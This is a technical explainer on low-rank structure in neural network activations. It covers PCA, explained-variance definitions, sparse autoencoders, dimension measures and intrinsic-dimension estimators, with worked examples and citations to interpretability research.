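# Low-rank structure in neural network activations and reconstruction from principal directions

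## Activations, principal directions and sparse dictionaries

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors called activations, one per stage of the computation. Activations have low-rank structure when they vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. In a language model, an activation has anywhere from several hundred to tens of thousands of coordinates. If most of the variation at one stage runs along a few dozen directions, a few dozen numbers are enough to reconstruct each activation at that stage with little error.

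The two main methods for finding such short descriptions are principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders. PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most and uses the same few for every input. Sparse autoencoders learn many more directions and use a different small set for each input. Researchers usually judge both methods by the percentage of variance they reproduce, a figure that is easy to misread.

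### Three places to look in a transformer

Most of the measurements come from transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

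*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these blocks connect through the residual stream, a running vector at each position that equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Each block takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back. The natural places to measure activations are therefore the attention outputs and MLP outputs that the blocks add, and the residual stream itself. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares all three in several models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. For that model, they collect 10 million activations at each site, each with 4,096 coordinates.

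An attention block's output is the sum of the outputs of several parallel heads, each limited to a subspace that often has 64 or 128 dimensions. In the standard design, the head dimensions add up to the model's full width, so the architecture alone does not restrict the sum to a smaller space. But the heads' subspaces can overlap, and the sum then occupies fewer dimensions than the full width.

Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Any structure worth finding there consists of directions, which need not align with the coordinate axes.

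### From activations to principal directions

A set of n activations from one site, each with d coordinates, forms the rows of an n-by-d matrix. Subtracting the average row from every row, a step known as centring, gives the matrix A. The covariance matrix is C = AᵀA / n. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any unit vector v, the variance of the activations along v is vᵀCv.

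The d principal directions are the eigenvectors of C. The first is the direction with the largest variance, and each later one has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along these directions.

The singular value decomposition, A = UΣVᵀ, gives the same directions without forming C. The columns of V are the principal directions. Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and each column of U holds the positions of the n activations along one direction, with the column scaled to unit length. The eigenvalues of C are λₖ = σₖ² / n, so an eigenvalue is a variance and a singular value is proportional to a standard deviation. A reader of a published "spectrum" needs to know which of the two is plotted, because a direction with a tenth of the largest singular value has a hundredth of the largest variance.

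The four activations (13, 7), (7, 1), (11, 3) and (9, 5) illustrate this. Their mean is (10, 4), and centring them gives (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance matrix has 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in both off-diagonal entries. The first principal direction is (1, 1)/√2, with variance 9, and the second is (1, −1)/√2, with variance 1. The singular values of the centred data are 6 and 2, and dividing their squares by the number of activations gives the same variances, 36/4 = 9 and 4/4 = 1. The first direction accounts for 90% of the total variance of 10.

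Without centring, the leading direction of the raw points lies about 23 degrees from the first axis instead of 45. It is almost parallel to the mean vector, which lies at 22 degrees, and accounts for 98% of the average squared length. Uncentred activations with a large enough mean would therefore look one-dimensional however they varied around it.

### Exact rank and approximate rank

The rank of A is the number of its nonzero singular values, which equals the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains every centred activation. The four points above have rank 2. If they were all on one straight line, the rank would be 1.

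Exact rank is a brittle quantity. The points (1, 1/3), (2, 2/3) and (3, 1) lie on a line, so after centring they have rank 1. Store them to two decimals, as (1, 0.33), (2, 0.67) and (3, 1.00), and the rank becomes 2. Language models compute in low-precision arithmetic, and rounding of this kind spills a little variance into practically every direction. Nonlinear steps inside the blocks tend to spread it further. Given enough activations, then, the measured matrix almost always has full rank d, and finding full rank is no evidence about how the network represents anything. (Given too few, the centred matrix has rank at most n − 1, which is a fact about the sample.)

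The relevant measure is therefore approximate rank, the number of directions with more than negligible variance, and it requires a cut-off. Wang and colleagues count the singular values above 1% of the largest, and note that 1% is about the resolution of bfloat16, a common low-precision number format. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, every singular value of the residual stream and of the MLP output exceeds this cut-off. For the attention output, 74.7% do, which leaves roughly a thousand of the 4,096 directions with negligible variance by this measure.

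The difference between the sites looks real, but the cut-off is lenient. One per cent of the largest singular value corresponds to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance, so every singular value can exceed the cut-off even when most of the variance lies in a few directions. Effective rank, which is computed from all the singular values, avoids the cut-off.

### Explained variance, and its double

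Suppose some method replaces each activation x with a reconstruction x̂. Write μ for the mean activation and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector. Then

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²).

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) both use this form. The value is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for a method no better than always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse. For a reconstruction from the first r principal directions, the formula reduces to (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the example, this is 9/10 for r = 1.

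Another formula is also called explained variance. It divides each activation's error by that activation's distance from the mean, averages these ratios, and subtracts the average from 1. The calculation for the four points, with only the first principal direction kept, is as follows.

| Centred activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
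| (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| (−3, −3) | (−3, −3) | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average error is 1 and the average squared distance is 10, so the ratio of averages gives 90%. For the same data and reconstruction, the average of the ratios is one half, so the per-sample formula gives 50%.

The two formulas can give different results because the ratio of averages weights each per-sample ratio by the activation's squared distance from the mean, while the per-sample formula weights them all equally. The per-sample formula therefore gives far more influence to activations near the mean, where the denominator may be close to zero and the ratio very large. The two agree when the ratio is uncorrelated with the squared distance. When it is correlated, either figure can be larger. In the example, keeping only the second principal direction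 lowers the ratio of averages to 10% but leaves the per-sample figure at 50%. The ratio of averages is the better default because its denominator is the variance of the data.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

PCA of d-dimensional activations yields at most d directions, all orthogonal. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use more than d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) start from the idea that a network represents features, meaning properties of the input, as directions in activation space. They propose that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Each active feature then looks like a faint activation of others, but this interference is tolerable as long as features are sparse, that is, rarely active at the same time. One of their small trained networks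 had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, it kept only the two most important, much as PCA would. When they were sparse, it began to represent more. A purely linear network never represented more features than it had dimensions. These toy networks show only that superposition can happen, and it remains a hypothesis that large language models use it on a large scale.

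A small example shows why PCA is the wrong tool if the hypothesis is right. Suppose three unit vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and each activation equals one of them, with all three equally common. The variance is the same in every direction, so any single direction explains 50% of it. A dictionary containing the three vectors reconstructs every activation exactly, using one vector for each.

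A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a one-layer network that tries to learn such a list from data. Its encoder computes a score for each of m entries, where m is usually several times d. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions that belong to the surviving entries, each multiplied by its score. In the common TopK version, the whole computation is

z = TopK(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

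TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The columns of W_d are the learned directions that make up the dictionary. The vectors bₑ and b_d are learned offsets, and in some versions the encoder first subtracts b_d from x. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make ‖x − x̂‖² small on average. In the example of three features in a plane, if the encoder's rows are the three feature vectors, an activation equal to the first vector gets scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. TopK with k = 1 then keeps only the score of 1, which is the correct strength for the first feature.

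The number of non-zero entries in z is called L0. With TopK, L0 is k, or less if some of the surviving scores are zero. Other designs penalise the sum of the entries during training or learn a threshold below which an entry counts as zero. L0 then varies from input to input, so the reported figure is an average. For the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues typically use a dictionary of 32,768 entries with k = 50. Describing an activation with fifty dictionary entries takes more information than describing it with fifty principal directions, because the principal directions are fixed in advance, whereas the SAE's description must also include which fifty of the 32,768 entries are active.

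Mixing the two definitions of explained variance has also distorted a comparison that used published SAE scores. *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of short forum posts, compared SAEs on a small language model with K-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. The first version took the SAE scores from a public website whose definition differed from the one used for the clustering scores. Clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched. With the same definition applied throughout, clustering explained 72–87%, about as much as plain SAEs and less than the better ones. The first result had seemed to count against SAEs, but stefanhex considered the corrected one evidence neither for nor against them.

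### Three questions inside one

The question "Are activations low-dimensional?" can mean at least three things, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

A question about low rank may concern the subspace that the activations span. The answer is then an exact or approximate rank, and low rank means that in some directions the activations are zero or nearly zero for every input in the sample. For example, a quarter of the attention-output directions in Llama-3.1-8B fall below the 1% cut-off.

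A claim of low rank may instead be about how the variance spreads within that subspace. A cloud of activations can span all 4,096 dimensions and still have 90% of its variance along one of them. A PCA reconstruction from that single direction would then score very well, though the other 4,095 directions hold the remaining 10% of the variance and may well affect the network's output.

A claim that activations are low-dimensional may instead be about their shape, as measured by intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because an angle is enough to locate any point on it, while the plane around it has intrinsic dimension 2. PCA cannot exploit this difference, because it works only with flat subspaces. Points spread evenly around a circle span two dimensions with equal variance along both, so neither their rank nor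 their spectrum shows that they can be compressed.

In the earlier example of superposition, three features share a plane and one is active at a time. If the strength of the active feature varies, the activations lie on three rays from the origin. They span the whole plane and have equal variance in every direction, so PCA finds no low-rank structure. Away from the origin, though, a single coordinate describes each ray. With thousands of features and several active at once, the rays become flat pieces of higher dimension, one for each combination of active features. Enough of these pieces can together span the full space, even though each activation needs only a few coefficients.

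## Ways to measure the dimension of a cloud of activations

A site with 4,096 coordinates has a spectrum of 4,096 eigenvalues, which researchers usually summarise as a single number called the dimension. Several formulas do this, but they weight large and small eigenvalues so differently that one can give 48 and another more than 3,000 for the same activations. Estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring activations instead of the spectrum, and they have different kinds of errors.

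### Directions needed for a share of the variance

The simplest measure is the smallest number r of principal directions for which

(λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ q,

where q is usually 90% or 99%. This r is also the number of directions that PCA needs to reach an explained variance of q.

Suppose that d = 4,096 and that the eigenvalues are proportional to 1/i, so that the second direction has half the variance of the first, the third has a third, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/4,096 ≈ 8.895. The first 47 add up to 4.438, just short of half, and the 48th brings the sum to 4.459, so it takes 48 directions to capture half the variance. It takes 1,683 to capture 90% and 3,748 to capture 99%. For this spectrum, each additional ten percentage points of variance multiplies the number of directions by about 2.4, so the result depends mostly on the choice of threshold.

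Counting only the singular values above a cut-off, such as the 1% of the largest that Wang and colleagues use, gives a different dimension again. In this example, the smallest singular value is 1/64 of the largest, or about 1.6%, so all 4,096 directions count.

The threshold measure also undercounts dimensions when the spectrum is flat. If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, 90 of them hold 90% of the variance, so a 90% threshold gives a dimension of 90. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) lists the properties that any sensible measure of dimension should have. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the cloud should not change the value, and m directions of equal variance should count as m. The participation ratio and the effective rank have this last property, which the threshold measure lacks.

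### Participation ratio

The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The participation ratio is 1 / (p₁² + … + p_d²), where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. It is 1 when one direction holds all the variance and r when the variance is split equally among r directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio.

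For the 1/i spectrum, the eigenvalues add up to 8.895 and their squares add up to 1.645, so the participation ratio is 8.895² / 1.645 ≈ 48. Explaining half the variance also takes 48 directions, but this is a coincidence. Chun and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a number of directions equal to the participation ratio typically explains 70–80% of the variance. For this spectrum, that number explains only 50%, so the rule is unreliable for spectra with long tails.

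Large eigenvalues dominate the participation ratio. If the first direction has a share p₁ of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 1/p₁², however the rest is spread. For example, if one of 100 directions has variance 100 and the other 99 each have variance 1, the participation ratio is 199² / 10,099 ≈ 3.9. Reducing the largest variance to 1 raises the ratio to 100, even though the other 99 directions are unchanged.

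### Effective rank

Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, from 2007, starts from the singular values. Each is divided by their sum to give a proportion, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_d), and

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy of the proportions. For r equal singular values, the entropy is ln r and the effective rank is r.

In the 1/i example, the singular values are proportional to 1/√i. Their sum is 126.5, the entropy is 8.0515, and the effective rank is about 3,140. The participation ratio is only 48 because it squares the variances, which gives more weight to the largest, while the effective rank uses their square roots, which gives more weight to the small ones. For example, the thousandth direction has a thousandth of the first one's variance but about 1/32 of its singular value.

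Some researchers compute the entropy from the eigenvalues, including Schulte and Rügamer (2026) in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, who note that effective rank uses the singular values instead. For the 1/i spectrum, switching from singular values to eigenvalues lowers the exponential of the entropy from 3,140 to 431.

| Measure | 4,096 directions, variance ∝ 1/i | 100 equal directions | 100 directions, one with 100 times the variance of each other |
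|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for 50% | 48 | 50 | 1 |
| Directions for 90% | 1,683 | 90 | 81 |
| Directions for 99% | 3,748 | 99 | 99 |
| Participation ratio | 48 | 100 | 3.9 |
| Exponential of eigenvalue entropy | 431 | 100 | 20 |
| Effective rank | 3,140 | 100 | 88 |

The outlier barely changes the effective rank, but the effective rank is very sensitive to a floor of noise. Suppose ten directions have variance 1 and the other 4,086 have none. The participation ratio and the effective rank are both 10. Adding noise with variance 0.001 in every direction raises the participation ratio to about 20, the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variance from 9 to 2,687, and the effective rank to about 3,400. A high effective rank is therefore weak evidence that a network uses thousands of directions, and a low participation ratio may reflect a single outlier. Plotting the whole spectrum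 avoids having to choose a single measure.

### Where linear and intrinsic dimension part

All these measures describe linear spread, so they can exceed the intrinsic dimension of a curved cloud. The participation ratio and the effective rank are both 2 for a circle, whose intrinsic dimension is 1. For the surface of a globe, the example in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024), both are 3, although the intrinsic dimension is 2.

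The gap can be as wide as the space allows. As t runs from 0 to 2π, the point

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2,048t, sin 2,048t)

traces a closed curve in 4,096 dimensions. With t spread evenly, every coordinate has variance 1/2 and no two are correlated. The participation ratio and the effective rank are both 4,096, the largest possible value, and PCA needs 3,687 directions for 90% of the variance. Yet a single number, t, locates every point.

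A formal definition of intrinsic dimension has to be local. Schulte and Rügamer use the pointwise dimension, which depends on the fraction of the data inside a ball of radius r around a point x. If this fraction shrinks like rᵐ as r goes to zero, the dimension at x is m. Halving the radius halves the fraction on a curve and quarters it on a surface.

### TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator

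TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates the intrinsic dimension m from the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours. The method assumes that the density of points is constant within distance r₂ of each point.

*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) shows that, under that assumption, the distribution of μ does not depend on the unknown density. In m dimensions, the ball that reaches to the first neighbour has a volume proportional to r₁ᵐ, and the shell between the two neighbours has a volume proportional to r₂ᵐ − r₁ᵐ. Both volumes follow the same exponential distribution, whose rate is the density. The ratio of the shell's volume to the ball's is μᵐ − 1, and it exceeds any value R with probability 1/(1 + R), so μ exceeds t with probability t⁻ᵐ.

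Hadfield sets out the estimation in four steps:

1. Compute the distances between all pairs of points.
2. For each point, find the two shortest distances and take their ratio μ.
3. Sort the ratios and estimate F(μ), the fraction of ratios no larger than μ.
4. Plot −ln(1 − F(μ)) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of m. (The largest ratio, where F = 1, has to be left out.)

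A maximum-likelihood version skips the plot and divides the number of points by the sum of all the values of ln μ.

Half of the ratios should exceed 2^(1/m), which is 2 for a curve, 1.41 for a surface, 1.07 in 10 dimensions and 1.007 in 100. The estimate therefore depends on differences of less than one per cent between distances in high dimensions.

The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel, from 2004, uses the k nearest neighbours. With Tⱼ the distance from x to its j-th neighbour, the estimate at x is

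m̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ ln(T_k / Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j from 1 to k − 1.

For k = 2, the estimate depends only on the TwoNN ratio. A larger k reduces random error but requires the density to stay constant over a larger region. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) uses TwoNN and describes it as robust to changes in curvature and density. Chun and colleagues point out that such a small neighbourhood makes the estimate highly sensitive to noise. A third estimator, Gride, compares the distance to one neighbour with the distance to the neighbour of twice that rank, for example the 32nd and the 64th. Researchers can change the ranks to repeat the estimate at several scales.

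### Samples, noise and the choice of tokens

Small samples lower the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law for a matrix that contains only some of the possible inputs and some of the neurons. When every coordinate is on record, as it usually is in an artificial network, only the sampling of inputs matters, and the law reduces to

1 / measured PR ≈ 1/n + 1 / true PR.

A true value of 48 would be measured as about 32 with 100 activations and 46 with 1,000. A true value of 1,000 would be measured as 500 with 1,000 activations. The law assumes that the activations have roughly the same length. The bias comes from terms in the formula where the same input appears more than once, and Chun and colleagues' proposed corrected estimator leaves these terms out.

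Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures this ratio for token representations, each averaged over a set of contexts. The averages still contain estimation error, which adds nearly the same variance in every direction. The variance behind this error differs by a factor of 700 across the training runs compared in the paper, so noise alone could explain a difference between two models. Splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between the two sets of averages corrects for this, because the errors in the two halves are independent and cancel on average.

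Nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate the dimension when it is high. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension and applied TwoNN and the MLE. Both gave estimates that were too low, and the error grew sharply as the dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours, k, did not remove the error. Hadfield also found that TwoNN underestimates the dimension of synthetic data.

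Neighbourhoods are hard to keep small when the dimension is high. In a ball of radius 1, a smaller ball at the centre that holds 1/5,000 of the volume has radius 0.43 if the dimension is 10, and 0.92 if it is 100. In 100 dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are therefore almost as far away as the edge of the data, and the assumption of constant density fails. It can also fail when the intrinsic dimension is low, if the shape is intricate. With 1,000 random points on the 4,096-dimensional curve above, the average gap between consecutive points is a thousandth of the circuit. The fastest coordinates complete two cycles within that gap, so consecutive points are usually no closer together than any other pair.

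Without centring, the mean acts as an outlier direction. If 100 directions each have variance 1 and the mean has a squared length of 99, the spectrum matches the outlier example, and the participation ratio falls from 100 to 3.9. Distances between points do not depend on the mean, so centring does not affect nearest-neighbour estimates.

A coordinate with unusually large values distorts both kinds of measure because it dominates both the covariance and the distances. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance removes the imbalance, but the result then depends on the coordinate axes, which have no special meaning in the residual stream.

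Even a few unusual tokens can greatly change the measured dimension. If the activations again have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, moving one activation in every thousand by 315 units along one of those directions adds about 99 to its variance and lowers the participation ratio from 100 to about 4. Excluding those tokens returns the ratio to 100. Anyone reporting a layer's dimension therefore needs to state which tokens went into the matrix, and whether they include special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text.

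Researchers also differ in how they pool text. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured effective rank on a single benchmark, Winogrande. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) built a separate matrix from the tokens of each long prompt, averaged the singular values over 300 prompts and three training runs, and computed the effective rank of the average. This measures the spread within a typical prompt. Suppose the activations in each of 300 prompts varied along a single direction, with equal strength across prompts, and the 300 directions were at right angles to each other. The averaged spectrum would have an effective rank of 1, while a single matrix of all the tokens would have an effective rank of 300.

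### Whether the estimators track intrinsic dimension at all

Many studies have estimated intrinsic dimension layer by layer, and nearly all found that the estimate rises in the early layers and falls later. Schulte and Rügamer argue that such a curve cannot show the true intrinsic dimension, because the true value can never rise from one layer to the next.

The proof uses the fact that most network layers are Lipschitz maps, meaning that a layer never stretches the distance between two points by more than some constant factor L. All the data within a radius r of a point therefore lands within Lr of the point's image, so the fraction of data within Lr of the image is at least the fraction within r of the original point. The fraction near the image cannot shrink faster as r goes to zero, so the pointwise dimension stays the same or falls. Linear layers, common activation functions, normalisation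 and residual additions are all Lipschitz. Standard self-attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, but it is on any bounded set, so the argument holds there.

The authors then estimated the dimension in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B from the last token of 10,000 WikiText prompts. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three. They also rose in the early layers of vision models, including when the authors analyzed each class of images separately in case the data lay on several unconnected surfaces.

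A more basic objection is that, by the strict definition, the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is zero at every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so the set of all finite prompts is countable. The set of activations at any layer is therefore also countable, and a countable set has dimension zero.

Both results concern the limit as the radius goes to zero, but estimators use the distances between actual neighbours. On a strip one unit long and 0.001 wide, points about 0.01 apart look like they lie on a line. If a layer widens the strip a thousandfold, they look like they lie on a surface, even though the strip's dimension was 2 all along and the layer is Lipschitz. So an estimate can rise because the geometry has really changed at the scale of the data. Schulte and Rügamer show that the estimates can't be read as true intrinsic dimensions, even to compare layers. They neither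 show nor claim that the estimates are uninformative.

They propose that the curves reflect how variance spreads over linear directions. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which moves the ratios towards 1. If two distances of 10 and 11 become 20 and 21, the ratio falls from 1.10, which is typical of about 7 dimensions, to 1.05, which is typical of about 14. Multiplying both distances by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged. Across the layers, the estimates closely follow the entropy of the eigenvalues in both vision and language models.

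There is also a theoretical reason to expect this resemblance between the curves. Hadfield considers a Gaussian cloud, in which the squared distance between two random points is a sum of squared normal variables weighted by the variances. A scaled chi-squared distribution with the same mean and variance has degrees of freedom equal to the participation ratio. In such a cloud, where neighbours are far apart, distances mainly reflect the spectrum.

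### Neighbourhoods of one word or of many

Even as a description of geometry at a finite scale, an estimate can mix up the effect of word class with the effect of how many different words the sample contains. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) ran Gride on activations from Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They used the activations at the final word of 10,000 text samples that ended in a noun and 10,000 that ended in a preposition. Nouns had the higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer, but the noun samples contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition samples only about 43. When they used 25 words from each class, with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

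This happens because activations for the same word in different contexts form a cluster. Suppose that N samples contain n different words equally often, so that each word has N/n samples, and that Gride compares the distances to neighbours k/2 and k. While k is below N/n, both neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how context moves a single word's activation. Once k/2 reaches N/n, both must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how the vocabulary is laid out. The switch begins at n = N/k different words, which is about 78 for 10,000 samples and k = 128. On average, then, the original comparison was between the layout of the noun vocabulary and the contextual variation of single prepositions.

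To test the formula, Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of 10,000 samples each, with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns. The switch came at the predicted point for every k from 16 to 512, in eight models, and also when the MLE replaced Gride. More variety in the final word lowered the estimate below that point and raised it, with diminishing returns, above it. The clustering the formula assumes was nearly perfect in the early and middle layers. It weakened in the last layers, where only 20–40% of the relevant neighbours in the most varied datasets belonged to the same word.

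For some data, the estimate is less sensitive to scale. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found no significant difference between MLE estimates for values of k from 5 to 1,000. Text, though, inevitably repeats tokens. In the embedding layer, copies of a token have identical vectors, so r₁ is zero and the TwoNN ratio is undefined unless the duplicates are removed. In deeper layers the copies differ, and the number of samples per word determines what the estimate describes.

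The dimension rose towards the middle layers on both sides of the switch, so Osman and colleagues consider the rise a real feature of the representations. Datasets close to the switch showed a second, sharper peak in the late layers, which the authors attribute to neighbourhoods that change from one word to many in those layers.

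## Reconstructing activations from a few principal directions

An estimate of intrinsic dimension does not come with a way to rebuild the activations from that many coordinates. PCA does, for any number k of principal directions:

1. Compute the mean activation μ and subtract it from every activation.
2. Find the first k principal directions and make them the columns of a d-by-k matrix V_k.
3. For each activation x, compute the coefficients z = V_kᵀ(x − μ), which are its positions along the k directions.
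4. Keep these k numbers and discard the rest of the activation.
5. Map back to d coordinates and add the mean: x̂ = V_k z + μ.

All activations share the same directions and mean, so the saving is large when there are many activations. Storing ten million activations with 4,096 coordinates each takes about 41 billion numbers. With k = 50, it takes 500 million coefficients, plus about 209,000 numbers for the directions and the mean.

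Let zᵢ be an activation's coefficient along the i-th of the d principal directions. Because the directions are at right angles, the squared error from reconstructing that activation with the first k directions is the sum of the squares of its discarded coefficients, z_{k+1}² + … + z_d². The average of zᵢ² over all activations is the variance along direction i, λᵢ, so the mean squared error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d.

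Suppose that d = 4 and the eigenvalues are 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 10.

| Directions kept | Mean squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% |

These are averages, and the error for a single activation can be much larger. An activation with coefficients 3, −2, 1 and 0.2 has a squared error of 1.04 when k = 2, close to the average. One with coefficients 0.5, 0.2, 2 and 0.1 has a squared error of 4.01, out of a squared distance from the mean of 4.30. The reconstruction loses almost everything that distinguishes this activation from the mean, even though the two directions explain 90% of the variance overall.

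A common way to choose k is to plot the eigenvalues in order and look for an "elbow", a point after which they drop sharply. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) apply PCA to 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each and find no clear elbow, which they say is common in practice. They also recommend computing the directions from the singular value decomposition of the centred data, because forming the covariance matrix squares the singular values. If one singular value is 10⁸ times another, the ratio of the eigenvalues is 10¹⁶, and the smaller one rounds to zero in double precision. In single precision, this happens when the singular values differ by a factor of only a few thousand, so forming the covariance matrix can make directions with little variance appear to have none.

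### Why no other subspace does better

The guarantee behind PCA comes from work on psychological tests. In *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, Eckart and Young (1936) had a matrix of test scores, with a row for each test and a column for each person, and looked for the closest matrix of a given lower rank.

Let A be the centred activation matrix, with singular values σᵢ in decreasing order. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the k largest singular values of A, with their singular vectors, and setting the others to zero gives a matrix B that minimises the sum of the squared entries of A − B among all matrices of rank at most k. The minimum is σ_{k+1}² + σ_{k+2}² + …, and dividing it by the number of activations again gives the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. In this example, 100 activations would have squared singular values of 600, 300, 90 and 10, so the best matrix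 of rank 2 would have a total squared error of 90 + 10 = 100, or 1 per activation.

The rows of any B of rank k lie in some k-dimensional subspace. The closest point in that subspace to a centred activation is the activation's perpendicular projection. By Pythagoras, the squared error of this projection is the activation's squared length minus the projection's squared length. Averaged over the activations, the squared error is the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace, so the best k-dimensional subspace is the one that contains the most variance.

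Now let qᵢ be the squared length of the projection of the principal direction vᵢ onto the subspace. The variance inside the subspace is

λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + … + λ_d q_d.

Each qᵢ lies between 0 and 1, because vᵢ has length 1, and the qᵢ add up to k. The weighted sum Σλᵢqᵢ is therefore largest when qᵢ = 1 for the k largest eigenvalues and qᵢ = 0 for the rest, so the best subspace is the span of the first k principal directions. With eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, a plane can capture at most 9 of the total variance of 10.

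Bandeira and colleagues add that if the subspace need not pass through the origin, the best offset is the mean, which justifies the centring step. They also note that the best subspaces are nested. Adding one direction to the best subspace for k directions gives the best subspace for k + 1, so a single decomposition gives the reconstructions for every k.

### Linear autoencoders learn the same subspace

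A linear autoencoder is a network without nonlinearities that maps each input to k hidden units and is trained to reconstruct the input from them. On centred data, it computes x̂ = W₂W₁x, where the encoder W₁ is k-by-d and the decoder W₂ is d-by-k. Its reconstructions lie in the span of the k columns of W₂, so by the Eckart–Young theorem its mean squared error cannot be lower than PCA's. The two errors are equal when W₁ = V_kᵀ and W₂ = V_k. If λ_k is larger than λ_{k+1}, every optimal linear autoencoder therefore projects onto the same subspace as PCA.

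*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) showed that the error has no local minima other than the best solution when the eigenvalues are positive and distinct. All other points where the gradient is zero are saddle points, from which some change in the weights lowers the error. For k = 2 and the eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, there are six pairs of principal directions. The pair with variances 6 and 3 gives the minimum error of 1, and the other five pairs are saddle points. For example, the pair with variances 6 and 0.9 gives an error of 3.1, which falls as the direction with variance 0.9 rotates towards the one with variance 3. Gradient descent could in principle stall at a saddle point, but Baldi and Hornik considered this unlikely, based on simulations.

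The hidden units need not correspond to principal directions. For any invertible k-by-k matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves every reconstruction unchanged. With k = 2, one hidden unit might hold z₁ and the other z₁ + z₂. The decoder's columns are then v₁ − v₂ and v₂, which are 135 degrees apart, and the output is still z₁v₁ + z₂v₂. Baldi and Hornik expected training to end at a fairly random G. They gave this as the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA.

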